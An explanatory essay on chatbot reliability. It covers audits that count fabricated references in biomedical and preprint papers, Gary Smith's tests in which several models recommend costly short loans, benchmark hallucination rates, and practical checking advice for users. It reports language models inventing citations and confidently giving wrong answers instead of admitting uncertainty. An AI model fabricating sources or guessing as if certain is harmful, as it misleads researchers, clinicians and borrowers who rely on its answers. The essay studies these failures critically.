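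Maxim Topaz, a health researcher at Columbia University, set out to measure how often papers cite nonexistent references after an AI tool he was using to polish a paper inserted one. The journal noticed, according to Bove (2026) in *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work*. For *Fabricated citations*, published in The Lancet in May 2026, Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and their colleagues (2026) scanned 2,471,758 open-access biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 18, 2026. They checked the 97.1 million references that carried a PubMed identifier, the number of a record in the main index of medical research. When a reference did not match the record for its number, software and a language model filtered out formatting errors, and the team searched four databases for the title. They counted a reference as fabricated only if none of the four contained it.

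They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, or about one in 24,000 references and one in 880 papers. These averages don't show how the rate changed over time.

| Period | Papers with a fabricated reference | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | 0.04% |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 0.22% |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | 0.36% |

The share of affected papers therefore grew about tenfold, but more than 99.6% of papers in early 2026 still had no detected fabrication. The 12-fold rise given in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) and other reports is for fabricated references per 10,000 papers. That rate rose from about 4 in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025, then reached 56.9 in early 2026.

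Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) notes that 91% of affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, so most do not look like wholesale fakes. The rate was 57% higher in review articles, which other researchers and the writers of clinical guidelines rely on. The audit could not determine causes, and paper mills and deliberate fraud also produce false references. But the sharp rise began in mid-2024, as AI writing tools spread.

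Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 entries and found the system's classifications 91% precise, so some of the 4,046 are false alarms. The system probably also missed many fabrications, though nobody measured how many. An invented paper has no PubMed identifier, so the audit could catch a false reference only if the reference carried another paper's identifier.

Yin and colleagues avoided that restriction. They looked up the titles of 111 million references from three preprint archives and a sample of PubMed Central, the archive that Topaz and colleagues used. Some real references fail to match because of typing errors or obscure sources. Yin and colleagues measured how often this happened before chatbots became common and treated any later excess as an estimate of hallucinated references, so they cannot say which individual references are false.

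| Archive | Main fields | Estimated hallucinated references, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| bioRxiv | Biology | 0.21%, or 1 in 476 |
| PubMed Central | Medicine and biology | 0.27%, or 1 in 370 |
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics and computing | 0.39%, or 1 in 256 |
| SSRN | Social sciences and law | 1.91%, or 1 in 52 |

If the trends continued to the end of the year, the four archives gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025. The rate for PubMed Central is about 20 times what the Lancet figures imply for late 2025. Different methods probably explain much of the gap, and the true rate may lie between the two. In both audits, though, the steepest rise began in mid-2024. Yin and colleagues found higher rates in fields and papers whose wording suggests more use of language models, and they saw no sign of a plateau, despite the spread of retrieval. Neither audit goes past February 2026, so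 it is unclear from them whether the rate in the literature has also fallen, following the more recent decline in court cases.

Yin and colleagues also found the best evidence of a loop in science. Google Scholar creates entries for works that it has found only in other papers' reference lists, and a growing number of these entries match no real publication. An author who looks up an invented reference may find it there and cite it again. This could also hide invented references from auditors, because Yin and colleagues accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title. They warn that future models will learn false references from the same papers, but they did not test that. The part of the loop they observed runs through search engines and people, as with Griffin's posts.

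### Bans, checks and paywalls

To fix science, Smith and Funk proposed rewarding honest reviewing and having all journals impose lifetime bans on authors caught using fake data or LLM-generated prose. Banning authors for LLM-generated prose would punish a great many people. Bove cites a medical journal that found some AI-generated text in 36% of its papers, although only 9% of researchers had disclosed it. Taken literally, the rule might have ended Topaz's career for using an AI tool to polish prose. It would also miss the main fault, since AI-polished prose can be accurate and a person can copy a false reference by hand.

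Journals have been far more lenient. At the time of Topaz and colleagues' audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026). In one of the papers, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. The Decoder reports that arXiv has introduced its first sanctions for AI-related errors. Topaz and colleagues want publishers to check every reference automatically when a paper is submitted, and to screen papers already published. Such checks are cheaper and fairer than lifetime bans but, as with court filings, would miss real sources that authors misreport.

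Peer-reviewed journals are also a fair test of the remedy in Salon, vetting paid for by a paywall, because they already employ people to vet what they publish. Yin and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references, and 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. Vetting behind a paywall would keep out invented sources only if the vetters looked them up.

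## Smith's advice not to rely on chatbots for facts, tested against later models

Smith advises against relying on chatbots for facts because people who don't know an answer have no reason to trust the reply, and those who do know it don't need to ask. He gave this advice in two Mind Matters articles, *Large Language Models Are Often Wrong, Never in Doubt* (April 2024) and *Some Lessons From DeepSeek, Compared With Other Chatbots* (January 2025). He supports it with his argument that the models lack understanding and with a series of tests in finance, his own field.

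### The finance tests

For the 2024 column, Smith asked ChatGPT 3.5, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot financial questions, entering each prompt once. The journal version, *LLMs Can’t Be Trusted for Financial Advice* (Smith, 2024), covers 11 prompts. When asked whether to borrow for one year at 9% or for ten years at 1%, all three models chose the 9% loan. ChatGPT calculated the return on a life insurance policy as 11,878%, and none of the models accounted for how long the insured person might live. Gemini put the first-year return on buying a house at minus 530%.

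Another question concerned a retirement community that charges $3,500 a month plus a nonrefundable entry fee of $316,000. The effective rent depends on how long the resident lives there, which none of the models' answers took into account. Over ten years, the fee adds $2,633 a month, for a total of about $6,133 ignoring interest. Over five years, the total is $8,767. If the resident could have earned 5% on the money, the ten-year figure rises to about $6,850. ChatGPT's answer left out the fee, while Gemini's said the fee lowered the rent to $2,422.

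Smith says his readers knew at once that such answers were absurd. He is right, but this weakens his dilemma, because most people can tell that an 11,878% return on a life insurance policy is wrong even though they could not calculate the correct figure. The advice to take the 9% loan is more dangerous because it looks sensible.

In March 2025, Smith and two students, Isaac Warshaw and Valentina Liberman, asked four newer models 12 questions. In *LLMs Still Cannot be Trusted for Financial Advice* (Mind Matters, 2025), they report giving one point for a correct analysis with correct arithmetic and half a point if only the arithmetic was wrong. ChatGPT-4o scored 5, DeepSeek-V2 scored 4, Grok 3 Beta scored 3 and Gemini 2 scored 1.5. The only question all four got right was about a tax rule that many websites explain.

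That August, Smith asked GPT-5 whether to borrow $24,000 for a car over one year at 10% or over 20 years at 1%. According to Mind Matters' *What Kind of a “PhD-level Expert” Is ChatGPT 5.0?* (2025), GPT-5 compared the total interest and recommended the one-year loan. That comparison ignores the time value of money: a dollar due in 15 years is less of a burden than a dollar due now, because the borrower can invest it in the meantime. The 20-year loan costs about $1,170 more in interest, but its payments are about $2,000 a month lower in the first year. Smith calculates that a borrower who invests the difference comes out ahead at any return above 0.48%. At 4%, ignoring tax, the borrower would have enough after one year to cover all the remaining payments, with about $6,800 to spare.

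A borrower who would spend the difference might still be wise to pay off the debt quickly, but GPT-5's advice did not depend on that. A few of Smith's readers missed the real error because they assumed that any mistake must be in the arithmetic, which they checked and found nearly right.

In October 2025 Smith tried a similar question, about a $1,200 refrigerator, on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. He recounts in *Intelligence Demands More than Pressing a Lever to Obtain Water* (Mind Matters, 2025) that a correspondent blamed the poor answers on vague wording. Smith then spelled out the payment schedules. The arithmetic improved, but both models still chose one year at 12% over 20 years at 1%.

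Smith thinks chatbots have some uses. He grants that a bad tip about a film, restaurant or hotel may do little harm. On a Mind Matters podcast, *The Hype and Limitations of Generative AI* (2025), he called language models "really good" at producing plausible text quickly, though he was talking about disinformation. According to the summary of one of his columns, they also excel at simple coding tasks. He also approves of the tax program TurboTax, which uses a language model to write its messages to users but relies on experts for the calculations and the choice of questions.

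Smith objects to relying on chatbots where mistakes have serious consequences. His Mind Matters article *LLMs Are Bad at Good Things, Good at Bad Things* lists medical, legal, financial, athletic, business and political advice as examples. In *Large Language Models: A Lack-of-Progress Report*, published there in April 2025, he again concedes that factual answers are improving but predicts that the models will "never be reliable enough" for complex, high-stakes situations.

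### When checking is cheaper than finding

Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University who often discusses Smith's columns on his blog, responded to the dilemma in *AI can solve math olympiad problems but flunks tic-tac-toe*. He accepted it as literally true but said it leaves out experts who can test an answer they did not already know, for example by running code or looking something up.

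A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that finding an answer takes an hour, that checking a chatbot's answer takes five minutes, and that one answer in five is wrong. A user who asks and then checks spends five minutes every time, plus an hour in the one case in five where the answer fails. The average is 17 minutes. If *C* is the time needed to check, *F* the time needed to find the answer unaided and *p* the chance of an error, asking and checking saves time whenever

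C < (1 − p) × F

In this example, the check can take up to 48 minutes before the advantage disappears.

The average loss from trusting an answer without checking is *p* × *L*, where *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong and *L* is the loss from acting on a wrong answer. If *L* is half an hour of a bad film, the average loss is six minutes, and checking is not worth it. If *L* is 50 hours of trouble in court, the average loss is ten hours, and checking is worthwhile. Smith makes roughly the same distinction himself.

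Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Opening a link takes seconds and would have exposed the fabricated National Geographic article about bears. A computer can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it, as a commenter on Gelman's blog observed. Someone must still check that the formal statement means what it should, just as someone must read a real source to see whether it supports the claim.

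But the calculation assumes that the check catches every error. If it misses half of them and each missed error wastes 50 hours, asking and checking takes more than five hours on average, and the user would do better to spend the hour finding the answer. Smith's readers were in this position when they checked GPT-5's arithmetic. Anyone able to notice that the answer left out the time value of money could have chosen the loan without help, so the dilemma holds for this question. It also holds for people who could check but don't, like the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*.

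Another of Gelman's commenters, who signed as Dale, reported a mixed result. He asked DeepSeek to compare the present values of two income streams, and it used the wrong formula. Dale knew enough to object, although he misplaced a parenthesis in his own correction. After that was corrected, DeepSeek confirmed the result by calculating it year by year, a check he said few of his students would think of. He still found this worrying, because the wrong explanation had been as detailed and convincing as the right one.

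Many people who ask chatbots about money know less than Dale. WNYC's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* cites a JD Power survey of 4,000 people, in which 40% had used AI to help manage their finances in the previous three months. Blumberg (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that AI generally encourages sound habits, such as spending less and saving more for retirement. That may be better than no advice for someone who cannot afford an adviser. But prompts written by women or by people with lower financial literacy led to recommendations that would leave them with less wealth. The people who most need help may therefore get worse advice and be less able to notice.

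### How often current models guess

Researchers can measure how often a model is wrong when it answers, so trust doesn't have to be all or nothing, the way it is in the dilemma. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics for the testing firm Artificial Analysis. In the firm's first published results, only three models gave more right answers than wrong ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

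Artificial Analysis also reports what it calls a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate is therefore a share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly, so a rate of 50% does not mean that half of all its answers are wrong. The number of wrong answers per 100 questions is the rate multiplied by the number of those questions the model did not get right. In October 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November, Artificial Analysis reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The table shows what these rates would mean if each model answered 60 of 100 questions correctly. The last column leaves out partial answers and questions the model declined.

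| Model | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Share of its answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 1.6 | 3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 4.4 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 20 | 25% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 23.6 | 28% |

In reality, some models know more than others. Carbon's net score, its right answers minus its wrong ones, was 54 per 100 questions. Together with its 11% rate, this implies about 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones. Opus's net score of 48 implies about 65 right and 17 wrong, so it knew more than Carbon but gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

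Smith's complaint in January 2025 that language models are reluctant to say "I don't know" still applies to some leading models, but no longer to all. Even Carbon's error rate of about one answer in 14 is too high for a court filing. But the questions are meant to be hard and to test recall, so a chatbot that can search the web should do better on many of them.

Models have improved even more at problems they can work out. On the 2025 podcast, Smith compared language models to a student who memorizes formulas from hundreds of physics textbooks without understanding physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert up to about a day. The model got 49 of the final answers right. Several of those answers counted as wrong until the model's work exposed errors in the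 human solutions. A student who only recited formulas could not do that, and trainers could not have supplied the answers in advance. With only 50 problems, the true error rate could still be several percent. Each problem was also well defined, unlike most decisions about money, health or work.

### Smith's examples on newer models

Smith's best-known recent examples are deliberately silly. In 2025, he asked several models whether rotating a tic-tac-toe grid by 90 degrees would make the game harder. The rotated grid looks and plays the same, but the models discussed which direction of rotation would challenge experts more. Smith repeated the test on GPT-5 that August, and Gelman wrote in *chatbot still cant handle tic tac toe* (2025) that he saw no improvement.

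By January 2026 the results were mixed. In *Retroactively Validated Hype*, Gelman discussed a similar puzzle in which chess bishops and knights swap both their places and their moves, so the game stays the same. OpenAI's o1 had produced a long and confused analysis. Commenters tried newer models, and one reported that GPT-5.2 solved it immediately in its "thinking" mode, in which a model works through a problem before replying. Another found that Gemini 3 failed in its fast mode but corrected itself in its thinking mode. A third got a correct answer about tic-tac-toe from Gemini 3 Pro. These are single trials, and one commenter warned that the models could have found the puzzles and their solutions online.

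The general explanation in Gelman's post is that progress "retroactively" validates AI companies' hype. A company claims that its AI can do something it cannot, and a year later the claim is more or less true. He contrasts this with exaggerated scientific findings, such as the claim that subliminal smiley faces shift people's views on immigration, which never come true. He also thinks that engineers respond to examples like Smith's with general improvements as well as patches for single questions, and the physics results support him. But people who relied on the company's claim in the first year still got bad answers, and Gelman defends Smith's columns as a warning to them.

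In his January 2026 column for Mind Matters, Smith denied that his examples are mere "gotchas". He was replying to correspondents, not to Gelman. They had objected that nobody would really ask a chatbot about rotated grids. A silly question is a reasonable way to show that a chatbot is unreliable, but it can only expose a weakness in the model he tested. The loan questions are a better reply to his correspondents, because people really do ask about loans.

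Smith has also come to see that small tests like his are hard to interpret, because the models' answers vary at random. In Mind Matters' *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Inherently Frail and Unreliable* (2026), he asked Gemini 3 to draw a possum with five labeled body parts, a task GPT-5 had failed. Gemini succeeded twice, but it failed when he asked for six labels, or for a kangaroo or a rabbit, and one label read "vibarisaie". Smith concluded that Google's trainers had fixed Gemini's response to his original prompt. Then that prompt failed too, and he attributed the mixed results to chance instead.

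This casts some doubt on the 2024 tests, in which Smith gave each prompt once. But bad luck is not a plausible explanation for the models' answers about loans. Across the 2024 and 2025 columns described above, he reports eight answers to such questions, from five models, and all eight favored the short loan at the higher rate. All five models are now old, however, so these tests don't show how the models of late 2026 would answer.

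Gies Business (2026), the business school of the University of Illinois, reports that researchers tested GPT-5's financial advice on a few client scenarios. It made fewer mathematical mistakes than the version they had tested before, but its overall advice was still inadequate. The MIT finance professor Andrew Lo answered "no, not yet" when asked in June 2026 whether language models have their users' backs (Woods, 2026, *AI and Financial Agents with MIT CSAIL Professor Andrew W. Lo*).

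### What a careful user should do

Before asking a chatbot a question, it helps to decide how you would find out that the answer was wrong, and how much harm an undetected mistake would do. If the answer is easy to check, you can ask freely and check it. If a mistake would do little harm, the check may not matter. If a mistake would be serious and you couldn't catch it, the question is better taken to someone who could. A chatbot can still help you prepare for that conversation, for example by explaining terms or suggesting what to ask.

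It helps to check a chatbot's method before its arithmetic, because the errors in Smith's loan tests were omissions that recalculating the figures would not have revealed. Users can ask what the answer depends on and what would reverse it, then look up those points in a source the chatbot did not write. A spreadsheet or a dedicated program such as TurboTax is safer for calculations. Checking references means opening each one and reading the passage that is supposed to support the claim.

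The wording of the question matters too. Users can ask whether Russia sent bears into space before asking how many, and can say that "I don't know" is an acceptable answer. When the facts matter, a model that seldom guesses is the better choice, though it may not be the one that knows the most. It also helps to turn on web search for facts and the thinking mode for problems.

Asking the same question twice, in separate conversations, is a quick extra check on a chatbot's answer. In Mind Matters' *Large Language Models: Inconsistent Because They’re Unintelligent* (2025), Smith gave five models one statistics question and one finance question, each twice. Of the ten pairs of answers, three were right both times, three were wrong both times and four were split. Asking twice would have exposed the four split pairs, but half of the other six were wrong, so two matching answers are no substitute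 for looking up the fact.
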